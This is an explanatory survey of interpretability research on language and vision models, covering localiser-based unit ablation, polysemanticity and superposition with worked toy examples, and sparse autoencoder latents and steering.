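Some researchers look for groups of units from the start, using "localisers" from neuroscience. To find the brain's language areas, neuroscientists compare responses to sentences with responses to strings of made-up words. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied this comparison to language models, using 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words. Their units are the individual numbers in the output of each transformer block, of which a model with 32 blocks and 4,096 numbers per block has 131,072. They ranked the units by Welch's $t$:

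$$t = \frac{m_1 - m_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1 + s_2^2/n_2}}$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are a unit's average activations for sentences and non-words, ignoring signs, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of examples. A unit scores highly if its two averages are far apart relative to the variation within each set.

AlKhamissi and colleagues set the highest-ranked units to zero in ten models. Removing 0.125% of the units clearly impaired performance on tests of grammar and language understanding, while removing the same number of random units had little effect. With the top 1% removed, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating the word "fool", but it completed the sentence correctly when a random 1% was removed instead.

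The units responded more to ordinary language than to equations or computer code, so they were selective as well as causally important. But a model that can write only gibberish would presumably fail at arithmetic too, so these tests do not show that the damage was specific to language.

The ranking could also have selected units that are essential to all of the model's processing. Suppose one unit averages 1,000 for sentences and 999 for non-words, with a standard deviation of 1 in each set, which gives a $t$ of about 11. A second unit averages 3 and 1, with standard deviations of 4, which gives a $t$ of about 5.5. The first unit ranks higher although its average activation differs by only 0.1% between the sets, and zeroing it could do general damage, as zeroing the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B did. Random samples would rarely include many such units. Fixing the units at their average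 activations instead of zeroing them would largely avoid this problem.

### Units for mathematics and for other minds

Localisers for other abilities have worked less well. AlKhamissi and colleagues also looked for units specialised for demanding reasoning and for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people believe. They found evidence of reasoning units in only three of the ten models and of theory-of-mind units in only four.

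Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, tested this in 11 language models and five models that also process images. They contrasted ten stories about people with false beliefs with ten about misleading photographs for theory of mind, and hard with easy arithmetic for mathematics. They then zeroed the most responsive 1% of units, the least responsive 1% or a random 1%, and ran the models on three benchmarks for each ability.

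Removing the top units did not do significantly more damage than the controls on any benchmark. On MATH, a collection of mathematics problems, removing the least responsive units did significantly more damage. Removing the units selected for mathematics also hurt performance on theory-of-mind tasks more than removing the units selected for theory of mind did.

The two studies conflict less than their main conclusions suggest, since the first had already found little evidence of specialised reasoning units in most models. The method works much better for language, perhaps because sentences and non-words differ in vocabulary, grammar and meaning, all of which a language model needs constantly. Hard and easy arithmetic differ much less, and the localiser cancels out whatever they share. A unit that helps with all arithmetic would respond about equally to both and get a low rank, even though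 many MATH problems depend on it. This could explain why the least responsive units sometimes mattered more.

The small number of stories is another possible reason. A localiser always returns a top 1%, even if no unit has anything to do with the task. With over 100,000 units and only 20 stories, many units will rank highly by chance. Jamaa and colleagues recommend larger and more varied sets of examples.

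The studies also scored answers differently. AlKhamissi and colleagues checked which possible answer the model assigned a higher probability, whereas Jamaa and colleagues had the model generate its choice. A damaged model might still assign the right answer a higher probability but fail to generate it in the required form. Such failures would add errors unrelated to mathematics or theory of mind, and could hide a difference between the groups of units.

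### Reliable selection and causal effect

More examples make the selection of units more reliable. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, ran a localiser for each of 67 grammatical phenomena in seven language models, comparing grammatical sentences with nearly identical ungrammatical ones. They split the 1,000 pairs for each phenomenon in half and selected the top 1% of units from each half separately. On average across the models, the two selections shared between 63% and 95% of their units, compared with 1% expected by chance.

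They then removed the units they had found with one half and tested the model on the other half. Accuracy fell by 7.61 percentage points on average, compared with 1.68 for random units. Fixing the units at their average values also did more damage than random ablation. The fall in accuracy varied by model, from 20.91 points in a Gemma model to 0.76 in a DeepSeek model. Phenomena for which units were selected more reliably did not show significantly larger falls. A unit can therefore respond very consistently to a grammatical error without contributing much to the model's preference for the correct sentence.

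*On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) reports a larger contrast for groups of neurons associated with parts of speech in Llama 3. Ablating the key neurons for verbs changed the part-of-speech tag in 46.3% of cases, while ablating random neurons changed it in 4.5%. For nouns, the figures were 22.3% and 4.9%.

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* instead selected neurons by their estimated effect on the answer. Its 46 tasks consist of matched problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. The method, attribution patching, estimates the effect of counterfactual replacement for all the neurons at once:

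$$\text{estimated effect} = \big(a_{\text{alternative}} - a_{\text{original}}\big)\times\frac{\partial\,(\text{logit difference})}{\partial a}$$

The first factor is the change in the neuron's activation between the two problems. The second is how sensitive the gap between the two answers' logits is to that activation. A neuron that responds very differently to the two problems but does not affect the answer scores zero, whereas a localiser might rank it first.

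The study tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Researchers selected the top 0.1% of neurons for one task, replaced their activations with those from the alternative problem, and tested the model on other tasks. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on tasks of the same broad kind and by 2.5 on tasks of other kinds. For social reasoning, which includes inferring people's beliefs and emotions, accuracy fell by 7.9 and 2.0 points.

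These neurons therefore had specific effects in an area where Jamaa and colleagues' localiser had failed. The selection method may not fully explain the difference, because this study also used larger models, different units and a milder replacement than zero. Some harm was to be expected because the researchers selected neurons for their estimated effects, but the harm to other tasks of the same kind was not guaranteed.

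Removing neurons for language tasks led to grammatical mistakes but left reasoning largely intact, while removing neurons for physical reasoning led to wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences. This supports naming the groups after broad abilities, but it does not show what any one neuron in them represents. A neuron that matters for judging whether an object floats might carry information about its weight, its material or the liquid it is in.

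## How polysemanticity and superposition separate the three criteria

Some neurons are hard to describe with a single name because they respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network encodes more features than it has units by having features share them. A unit's strongest responses can then suggest one feature, while removing the unit damages others.

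### Units with several unrelated meanings

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) call a unit "polysemantic" if it responds to several unrelated features. Their example is the GoogLeNet unit from *Feature Visualization* that responds to both cats and cars. Its optimised images show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, not something in between, which suggests that the unit isn't driven by some subtle property that cats and cars share.

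Other researchers had already noticed such units. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) describes one in an image classifier. Images optimised to activate it combined a yellow dog with a bathtub, wherever the optimisation started. Geva and colleagues found an average of 3.6 recognisable patterns per neuron in a small language model, according to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum.

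A unit can respond to images that look different without being polysemantic. GoogLeNet detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads separately, and a later unit responds to both. Most people would call that one feature, a dog's head from any angle. Deciding whether a unit is polysemantic therefore requires judging which things are related, and the class selectivity index doesn't measure that.

Olah and colleagues traced one case of sharing through GoogLeNet's weights. One layer contains a unit that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer has no pure car detector and spreads the information about cars across several units that mostly detect dogs. The network could evidently separate cars from dogs, since it had done so one layer earlier. Olah and colleagues named this arrangement superposition and suggested that it frees units for more important tasks. Later layers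 can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two do not appear together.

Polysemantic units make a network harder to understand from its weights. If a unit with five meanings feeds another unit with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections between features.

### Three features in two units

A very small network is enough to show what sharing does to the evidence about a unit. Suppose a layer has two linear units, whose activations can be negative, and must carry three features, only one of which is active at a time. Each feature has its own direction, and the three directions are 120 degrees apart:

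$$d_1=(1,\;0)\qquad d_2=(-0.5,\;0.87)\qquad d_3=(-0.5,\;-0.87)$$

When feature 2 is present, unit 1 has an activation of −0.5 and unit 2 has an activation of 0.87. To read feature $j$, the next layer projects the two activations, $a$, onto that feature's direction and sets any negative result to zero:

$$r_j=\max(0,\; d_j\cdot a)$$

With feature 2 present, the reading for feature 2 is (−0.5)(−0.5) + (0.87)(0.87), which is 1 after rounding. The reading for feature 3 is (−0.5)(−0.5) + (−0.87)(0.87), or −0.5, which becomes 0. The other pairs of features work the same way, so the network recovers all three features perfectly from two units.

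| Feature present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Readings for features 1, 2, 3 | Readings without unit 2 | Readings without unit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0.25, 0.25 | 0, 0.75, 0 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0.25, 0.25 | 0, 0, 0.75 |

Unit 2 has a positive activation only for feature 2, so anyone looking at its top examples would call it a feature 2 detector. They would call unit 1 a feature 1 detector by the same method. If we count only positive activations, both units have a class selectivity index of 1.

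Removing a feature 2 detector should harm only feature 2. Removing unit 2 leaves feature 1 intact but makes features 2 and 3 indistinguishable, since both give a reading of 0.25 whichever of them is present. Removing unit 1 erases feature 1 and leaves the other two at 0.75, still easy to tell apart. If the three features are equally common, both units have a mean of zero, so zero ablation and mean ablation are the same.

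The total damage, measured as the squared error in the readings summed over the three features, does not show this difference. It is 1.25 without unit 2 and about 1.13 without unit 1. A researcher who had only these totals and the two selectivity scores would conclude that the units were similar.

Unit 2's content is the contrast between features 2 and 3. The next layer treats activities of 0 and −0.87 differently, which it would not do if both meant only that feature 2 was absent. Changing unit 2 from 0.87 to −0.87 while feature 2 is present makes the network read feature 3 at full strength. The top examples give no hint of this, though the inputs that drive the unit most strongly negative would have.

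Unit 2 also carries information that this network does not use. If one of the three features is always present, unit 2 takes a different value for each, so an observer could identify the feature from unit 2 alone. But without unit 1 the network does not detect feature 1, because the next layer does not use a zero in unit 2 as evidence of any feature.

The example applies only in a limited way to real neurons, because its feature directions can be rotated without changing the network's behaviour. If we turn all three directions by 90 degrees, the readings stay the same, but unit 1 now carries the contrast between features 2 and 3, and unit 2 separates feature 1 from the rest. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) say in *Toy Models of Superposition* that such a layer has no "privileged basis", and that asking whether its individual units are interpretable makes no sense. Their example is a transformer's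 residual stream. The units of a convolutional layer or an MLP block are different, because the network applies a function such as ReLU to each one separately.

### Why rare features make sharing worthwhile

Sharing neurons makes the readouts wrong when features are present together. With features 1 and 2 both at 1, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the readout for each feature is only 0.5. With all three at 1, the activations cancel to (0, 0), and every readout is 0.

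How much this error matters depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each feature is present independently with probability $p$. The expected squared error of the shared arrangement is then $1.5p^2+1.5p^3$. Giving two features a unit each and always guessing the average value, $p$, for the third has an expected squared error of $p(1-p)$. Sharing is better whenever $p$ is below one third. At $p=0.01$, its error is about 65 times smaller, because among inputs that contain any feature, only about one in a hundred contains more than one.

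Elhage and colleagues found that small networks learn such arrangements by themselves. Each network had to squeeze a list of invented features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct the list:

$$h=Wx \qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h+b)$$

Here $x$ holds the values of the features, each column of $W$ is one feature's direction, and $b$ is a set of constants. Each feature was zero with a chosen probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. Some features were more important than others, meaning errors in them added more to the loss.

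The network had five features to represent in two dimensions. When the features were never zero, it gave the two most important features a dimension each and ignored the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four features along two pairs of opposite directions. When each was zero 90% of the time, it stored all five in a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues note that the best arrangement for three equally important and equally rare features in two dimensions is an equilateral triangle, as in the worked example.

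The ReLU is essential. For a purely linear network, the loss behaves roughly like

$$L \sim \sum_i I_i\big(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2\big)^2+\sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_j\cdot W_i)^2$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$ and $W_i$ is its direction. The first sum falls as the network represents more features. The second is the cost of interference, and it rises whenever two directions are not perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues conclude that a linear network never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions. In the triangle, every pair of directions has a product of −0.5, which a linear network would have to count as an error. The ReLU sets these negative readings to zero, so they cost nothing as long as only one feature is present.

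Positive interference is harder to remove. In a pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so one feature at full strength also produces a reading of about 0.31 for each neighbour. The network learns negative constants that remove these weak false readings, but they also remove weak true ones.

These experiments show that ordinary training can produce superposition, but the networks only had to reproduce synthetic features or do simple calculations on them. Elhage and colleagues say it is "very unclear" how far the results extend to real networks. If they do, the units that are easy to name may be unrepresentative. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that rare features are natural candidates for superposition, whereas frequent ones may need cleaner directions. A researcher who studied only the units with one clear meaning would then learn mostly about common or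 important features.

### When units cannot go negative

Elhage and colleagues also put a ReLU on the units in the middle of the network, which gives those units a privileged basis. With ten features and five units, whether a unit represented one feature or several depended on how often the features were present. When each was present at least half the time, every unit represented a single feature. When each was present between about 20% and 50% of the time, the three most important features kept units of their own and the next three shared two units, so one network can contain both single-feature and polysemantic units. When each was present less than about 8% of the time, every unit was polysemantic.

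The three features that share two units have a kind of binary code:

| Feature present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | on | on |
| B | on | off |
| C | off | on |

Unit 2 responds to A and C, which may have nothing in common. Its activity indicates A when unit 1 is also on and C when unit 1 is off, so a list of the inputs that excite unit 2 isn't enough to determine what its activity indicates to the next layer on a given input. If we fix unit 2 at zero, A produces the same activations as B, and C produces the same activations as no feature at all. An average over all inputs would combine these two failures into a single number.

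This code is an idealisation, and the solutions came from the best of 1,000 networks trained at each setting. But it illustrates the point about real units more directly than the triangle does, because its units are rectified, like most of those in the earlier vision experiments.

### Polysemantic units without superposition

A unit can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose two linear units represent only two features, X along (0.71, 0.71) and Y along (0.71, −0.71). There are as many units as features and the directions are perpendicular, so the features don't interfere. But unit 1 responds equally to both. If we remove unit 2, either feature alone produces the activations (0.71, 0), which the network decodes as 0.5 of X and 0.5 of Y.

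Unit 2 again carries a contrast between two features, and removing it again makes them indistinguishable. This happens only because the features lie at an angle to the units, an arrangement called distributed coding. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) explains polysemanticity partly by features being spread over several neurons, and gives superposition as a further possibility.

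A researcher has to look beyond single units to tell the two arrangements apart. In the perpendicular case, removing the direction (0.71, 0.71) erases X and leaves Y unchanged. In the triangle, the three directions add up to zero, so $d_2=-(d_1+d_3)$, and no linear change to the activations can alter feature 2 without also altering feature 1 or feature 3. Removing feature 2's direction erases feature 2 but lowers the other two readings to 0.75.

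Polysemantic units can also form when a network has enough neurons to represent each feature separately. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites work by Lecomte and colleagues in which such units arose incidentally, from noise in the units or from a training penalty that favours sparse activity. The number of polysemantic units is therefore a poor estimate of how much superposition a network contains.

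### Whether the earlier results foreshadowed superposition

In hindsight, the DeepMind finding that selectivity is a poor guide to importance looks like early evidence of superposition. If features share units, some units without clear selectivity should be essential to the network, and removing some clearly selective units should have unexpected effects. Several earlier lines of work had also weakened the assumption that each unit represents one thing.

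*New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* credits the term "mixed selectivity" to Rigotti and colleagues, who used it in 2013 for cells in the prefrontal cortex that respond to combinations of variables. The monkeys in their study had to remember two objects and the order in which they appeared. Some cells fired for a particular object mainly when it came first and the monkey was doing one of two tasks. After Rigotti and colleagues removed each cell's average preference for a variable such as the task, no cell was selective for that variable on average, but they could still decode it from the cells' joint activity. Morcos and colleagues cited this work as consistent with their finding.

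Mixed selectivity superficially resembles superposition, but it spreads a few variables over many dimensions, whereas superposition fits many features into few. The task, the first object and the second object made 24 combinations, and activity in the monkeys' cells varied along as many as 24 dimensions. In simulated cells that were each selective for a single variable, activity varied along fewer than eight.

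The extra dimensions are useful because they let a weighted sum pick out particular combinations. For example, a weighted sum of "A is present" and "B is present" cannot indicate that exactly one of them is present, but it can if the sum also includes a cell that fires only for A and B together. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* stresses that only non-linear mixing brings this advantage. The mixing in the triangle is linear, because each feature adds its own direction to the activations.

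A cell's mixed selectivity may not be permanent. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* reports that the selectivity of prefrontal cells changed during learning from random, non-linear mixtures to a smaller, more structured set of preferences.

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) was the earliest challenge to the idea that individual units in artificial networks carry meaning. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the test images that most strongly excited single units in a digit classifier and in AlexNet, then did the same for random directions in activation space. The images for a random direction were as similar to one another as those for a single unit. For example, one direction in the digit network picked out digits with a loop at the lower left. They inferred that meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole,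 rather than in individual units.

They judged the images by eye, and the triangle shows how that could mislead. Almost any direction we draw through the three features lies closer to one of them than to the other two, so its top examples all show that one feature. Every such direction looks interpretable, though only three belong to features. Top images therefore cannot show which directions the network uses.

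Later comparisons partly restored the case for individual units. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) favoured the view that training aligns meaning with units, and Zhou and colleagues found that individual classes depended more on units than on random directions. Both results count against the strong reading of Szegedy and colleagues' claim, but they are compatible with superposition, because features would not occupy random directions.

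In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) went beyond random directions by learning a direction for each concept. According to *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023), the method represents a concept by a weight for every convolutional unit, and Fong and Vedaldi recommended a version with 16 non-zero weights for explaining objects. This is much closer to the later idea of features as directions that share units. But concepts can share units even when there is no shortage of dimensions. A layer of 256 units has more than enough dimensions for 50 perpendicular directions, yet 50 concepts with 16 units each would require 800 assignments, an average of about three concepts per unit.

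The DeepMind paper already contains some of the vocabulary needed to discuss polysemanticity and superposition. Morcos and colleagues defined a "single direction" as either one unit or a linear combination of units. They tested combinations by adding random noise to all the units at once, and networks that had memorised shuffled labels were again more fragile than networks trained on the true ones. They also reported that batch normalization makes units more likely to carry information about several classes. A reader who knows about superposition could easily take this as a description of polysemantic units.

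The selectivity experiment removed only single units, and the paper never proposes that a network might encode more features than it has units. Its explanation of why memorising networks are fragile concerns how many directions a network uses, whereas superposition concerns how many features fit into those directions. At least in the smaller experiments, the networks also had enough room for their classes. The digit classifier had ten classes and 128 units in each hidden layer. It may still have lacked room for features such as strokes and loops, but nobody measured those.

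Other explanations fit the ablation results just as well. One is redundancy, the opposite of packing too many features into too few units. Another is that the features merely lie at an angle to the units, which would also produce units with low selectivity and high importance, as in the network with X and Y.

Leavitt and Morcos also found that penalising class selectivity in units reduced it in other linear directions too, which superposition alone would not predict. This is not decisive evidence against superposition in ordinary networks, because they searched for perpendicular directions and superposed features are not perpendicular.

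The earlier results are therefore better described as compatible with superposition than as evidence for it. They gave researchers good reason to stop treating units as the natural parts of a network, but the idea that features outnumber units needed other support. That support came first from Olah and colleagues' tracing of the car circuit and then from the toy networks. Elhage and colleagues trace the idea to older work on distributed codes in neuroscience and on compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements.

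### Clearer divisions in subspaces than in units

In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) tested whether a network that looks disorganised when examined one unit at a time is organised in some other set of directions. They looked for double dissociations, a standard that neuroscientists use when studying brain damage. Two functions are doubly dissociated if damage to one part impairs only the first function and damage to another part impairs only the second.

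They used three methods to divide a layer's activity into one part for each function and a remainder. The strictest sorts the units into groups. A looser one rotates the activation space first, so that each part is a subspace, a set of directions that may involve every unit. The loosest allows any reversible linear transformation within set limits, so the directions need not be perpendicular.

Saha and colleagues applied this to recurrent networks trained on 11 tasks modelled on cognitive science experiments. In one task, the network must respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in another it must report which of two overlapping stimuli is stronger. Saha and colleagues set one part of the transformed activity to zero at every time step, transformed the activity back and measured performance on both tasks. The scores below are higher when removing a part harms the task it is associated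 with, and lower when it harms the other task.

| Method of division | Networks with softplus units | Networks with tanh units |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| General linear transformation | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Softplus, a smooth approximation of ReLU, never gives a negative output, whereas tanh outputs range from −1 to 1. The difference between the networks is what we would expect from Whittington and Dorrell's argument that units tend to specialise when they cannot go negative.

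The tanh networks also clearly show selectivity without a matching causal role. About 30% of the units were specialised for one task, judged by how much their activity varied during each task. Removing them harmed the other task so much that the score was zero, and searching for a better grouping of units raised it only to 0.08. A researcher who ablated units would have concluded that the network's two tasks were inseparable, although a rotation separates them fairly well.

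Some of the improvement could come from the search itself, because a more flexible transformation has more chances to find a division. The search is unlikely to explain all of it, because Saha and colleagues tested each division on data they had not used to find it, and the most flexible method did slightly worse than rotation in the softplus networks.

They found the same pattern in larger models, using information instead of ablation. In Swin-Base, an image model, they tried to separate an image's content from its artistic style. An image's nearest neighbours in the style part shared its style 1.1 times as often as its neighbours in the content part when the parts were groups of units, 7.2 times as often after rotation, and 16.1 times as often after a general linear transformation. Grammar and meaning separated similarly in language models, but style separated poorly in ResNets, a family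 of image classifiers.

These ratios show which subspace holds the information, but not whether the models rely on it there. As a next test, Saha and colleagues suggest removing the content subspace to see whether the model stops recognising objects but still judges textures correctly. They also distinguish their question from superposition, because two tasks can occupy separate subspaces that spread across every unit even when the network has more dimensions than it needs. A rotation is therefore enough to explain much of what unit ablation missed in the tanh networks, without assuming that features outnumber units.

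## The same three questions for learned features

Rotating a layer's activation space gives a new set of directions, but no more of them than the layer has units. If the layer represents more features than that, researchers need a larger set. In language models, they now usually look for one using sparse autoencoders, and the directions these autoencoders find have largely replaced neurons as the objects of study.

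### A dictionary of directions

A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its encoder turns the activations $x$ into one number per dictionary entry, and its decoder uses those numbers to rebuild the activations:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad\qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j z_j\, d_j$$

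Here $z_j$ is the activation of entry $j$, $d_j$ is its direction, and $\sigma$ is a function such as ReLU that sets many of the numbers to zero. Training minimises

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\,S(z)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second grows with the number or size of the active entries, and the researcher chooses its weight, $\lambda$. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used dictionaries of 73,728 entries for a layer of Gemma-2-2B, 32 times the number of units in the layer. An average of 80 to 320 entries were active at a time.

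Most researchers call the entries "features", but an entry may not correspond to a property that the network encodes. The other common name, "latent", doesn't imply that it does.

In the ideal case, a learned latent's selectivity, causal importance and content all agree, which is why people expected so much of this method. Suppose an autoencoder trained on the layer with two units and three features has learned three latents whose directions are the three feature directions. When feature 2 is present, the activations are (−0.5, 0.87), only latent 2 fires, and the decoder rebuilds the activations exactly. Each latent fires for one feature, so its selectivity index is 1. Zeroing latent 2 subtracts $z_2d_2$ from the activations, which erases feature 2 when it is present and changes nothing when feature 1 or 3 is present instead, whereas removing unit 2 made features 2 and 3 indistinguishable.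 Adding $d_2$ when no feature is present makes the next layer respond as if feature 2 were present.

But neither term of the training loss involves the rest of the network. A latent may fire for one kind of input because this describes the activations economically, even if later layers don't use its direction. Unlike units, latents are also not parts of the network, so researchers test them by editing the layer's activations. They either subtract a latent's contribution, as above, or add a multiple of its direction, which is called steering.

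### What activates a latent and what it does

Researchers usually name a latent as they name a neuron, by asking a language model to describe the texts that activate it most. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared these descriptions with two others based on the latent's output. The first uses the tokens that score highest when the latent's direction is multiplied by the model's final weights. The second uses the tokens whose logits change most when researchers amplify the latent.

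The researchers tested each description in two ways. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the latent and five that should not, and the description passed if the first five activated the latent more on average. In the output test, the model under study wrote three sets of texts, one while the researchers amplified the latent and one while they amplified each of two random latents. Another language model then had to pick the set that matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

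Descriptions based on inputs usually did better than those from other individual methods on the input test, but worse on the output test. For latents in Gemma-2 2B's residual stream, input-based descriptions passed the output test 49.2% of the time, compared with 56.5% for descriptions based on the model's final weights. Combining the methods generally gave the best results on both tests.

One latent fires mainly on text about competition in business and finance, but amplifying it makes the model write about war. Phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war" connect these two findings. Together, the findings suggest a reading that neither would have suggested alone, that the latent's activity means *war may be the next word here*. If so, firing on a report of rival bids is correct even if the report never mentions war.

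Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 latents. The descriptions were similar for 41% of the latents and covered different aspects that made sense together for 23%. For another 23%, the output description was a broader version of the input description, and for 13% the two had no clear relation. The sample included only descriptions that had passed both tests, so clear mismatches are probably more common among latents in general.

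Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored the two sides separately. They listed the 20 tokens that each latent's direction favours most. The input score is the share of the latent's most activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they amplified the latent while the model read "In my experience," and calculated

$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{amplified}} - P_{\text{original}}, \qquad P = \Big(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p$$

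where $p$ is the probability of the highest-ranked token on the list, $r$ is its rank among the model's predictions and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary.

| | "Primary" latent, layer 8 | "Hair" latent, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Input score | 0.82 | 0 |
| Output score | 0.000005 | 0.81 |
| Effect of steering | None at low or medium strength; repeats "school" at high strength | Coherent text about hair at the best strength |

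Of 6,800 latents from two Gemma-2 models, few had both a high input score and a high output score. Latents in the first half of each model tended to have high input scores, those in the last third had high output scores, and those in between scored low on both.

The scores exaggerate this split between selectivity and causal effect because they compare a latent's inputs and its effects on the output with the same list of tokens. A language model predicts the next token, so a latent that helps it predict "hair" should fire on the word before, perhaps "curly". Such a latent would have an input score of zero however selective it was. The scores also exaggerate the mismatch for the "primary" latent. When Arad and colleagues steered with it strongly, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". We would expect this specific error if the latent's activity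 means *the current word is "primary"*.

The low scores in the middle layers may have a similar explanation. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out that a latent can change what the model attends to from one position, or how strongly later positions attend to that position. Such a latent could have a precise function without being tied to any recognisable token.

The output score is still useful in practice. Arad and colleagues discarded latents with output scores below 0.1 and tested the rest on AxBench, a set of steering tasks. Filtering raised the average AxBench score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. The two- to threefold improvement they highlight comes from comparing the filtered latents with an earlier paper's lower results. Asking the model in the prompt to include the concept scored about 1.07 at both layers.

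### Predicting an intervention from activations

Researchers who want to change a behaviour often choose latents whose activations vary with it. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give an example in which this fails. Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Zeroing the latent that a standard method ranked first for this kind of task barely changed that probability, but zeroing the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, which means the 23rd latent had been making the correct answer less likely.

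Guo and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the network, activations and outputs recorded on ordinary text cannot determine the effect of an edit that moves the activations in a direction they never normally vary in. In their simplest case, two activations are always equal on ordinary text, and the output depends only on the second. The first activation predicts the output perfectly, but changing it alone does nothing. No amount of ordinary text would reveal this, because the two activations differ only when somebody intervenes.

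The network's derivatives, which attribution patching uses, supply the missing information. Across four models, estimates based on them correctly predicted whether zeroing a latent would raise or lower the output in 91% to 97% of cases where zeroing had any effect, compared with 17% to 35% for a linear probe. The probe did worse than chance because it read only the last token of each prompt. Many latents never fire there, so it predicted no effect for them, which Guo and colleagues counted as wrong. Part of the gap therefore comes from reading only one token, although probes that averaged over all positions still overstated the effects overall.

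### Steering at more than one strength

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, checked the label, the activations and the effects of steering for the same latents. One latent in Qwen3-1.7B fires most strongly on statements in which the writer says it is an AI. When asked about its identity, the unsteered model made such a statement 87.5% of the time. Steering towards the latent at a strength of 500, about a third of the typical size of the layer's activations, made the model adopt the voice of a contemplative philosopher. At 1,000 the statements about being an AI had disappeared, although steering should have made them more common.

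Only a minority of the philosophical answers were fully coherent. A similar latent in Gemma-2-2B is a clearer case. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered away from it, the model stopped disclaiming and began to speak as "we", in fluent text. They screened the 50 top-ranked latents in Qwen and found no further coherent switches, because steering usually damaged the model's writing before it changed the style. Steering can push activations well outside their normal range, so an effect at high strength is weaker evidence about a latent's ordinary role than an effect at a strength the latent reaches without steering.

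Ablation has the opposite weakness. *Many Are My Names* (2026) notes that it understates a latent's role when other latents carry the same behaviour. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that Qwen could do without any one of three latents, whose labels relate to philosophy, AI disclaimers and wonder. When they suppressed all three, instructions for cooking soup or changing a tyre turned into sentences filled with placeholder words. A strict automatic check found placeholders in 7 of 72 texts. Suppressing three latents disturbs the activations more than suppressing one, but equally large disturbances in random directions produced placeholders in only 6 of 2,400 texts.

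None of the three labels mentions recipes or tyres. The labels may be too narrow, or the three directions together may overlap with something the autoencoder did not isolate.

### Different dictionaries for the same network

Unlike a network's units, which exist whether or not anybody studies them, the list of latents depends on how researchers train the autoencoder. Many had hoped that a large enough dictionary would recover the network's true features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) explain that such a list would have to be unique, complete and made of parts that cannot be divided further.

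The first experiment moved latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. In a GPT-2 dictionary of 1,536 latents, 657 had no close counterpart in a dictionary of 768. Adding latents like these to the smaller dictionary usually improved its reconstructions, which shows that the smaller dictionary had been incomplete.

Larger dictionaries are more complete, but some of their latents may combine simpler features. Suppose a network encodes three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six latents can represent a blue square with two of them, "blue" and "square". A dictionary of nine can have one latent for every combination, so a blue square takes only one. The sparsity penalty favours the second dictionary, even if the network itself handles colour and shape separately.

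To find such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder, with only 2,304 entries, on the directions of 49,152 GPT-2 latents. It broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into entries for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. These entries resembled the latents of ordinary small dictionaries. But the second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the Einstein latent may include something these entries don't capture.

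Ablating the Einstein latent would not tell us whether the network represents Einstein as one thing or as a combination of components. Subtracting the latent also subtracts some of each component, so we would expect the model to get worse at questions about Einstein either way.

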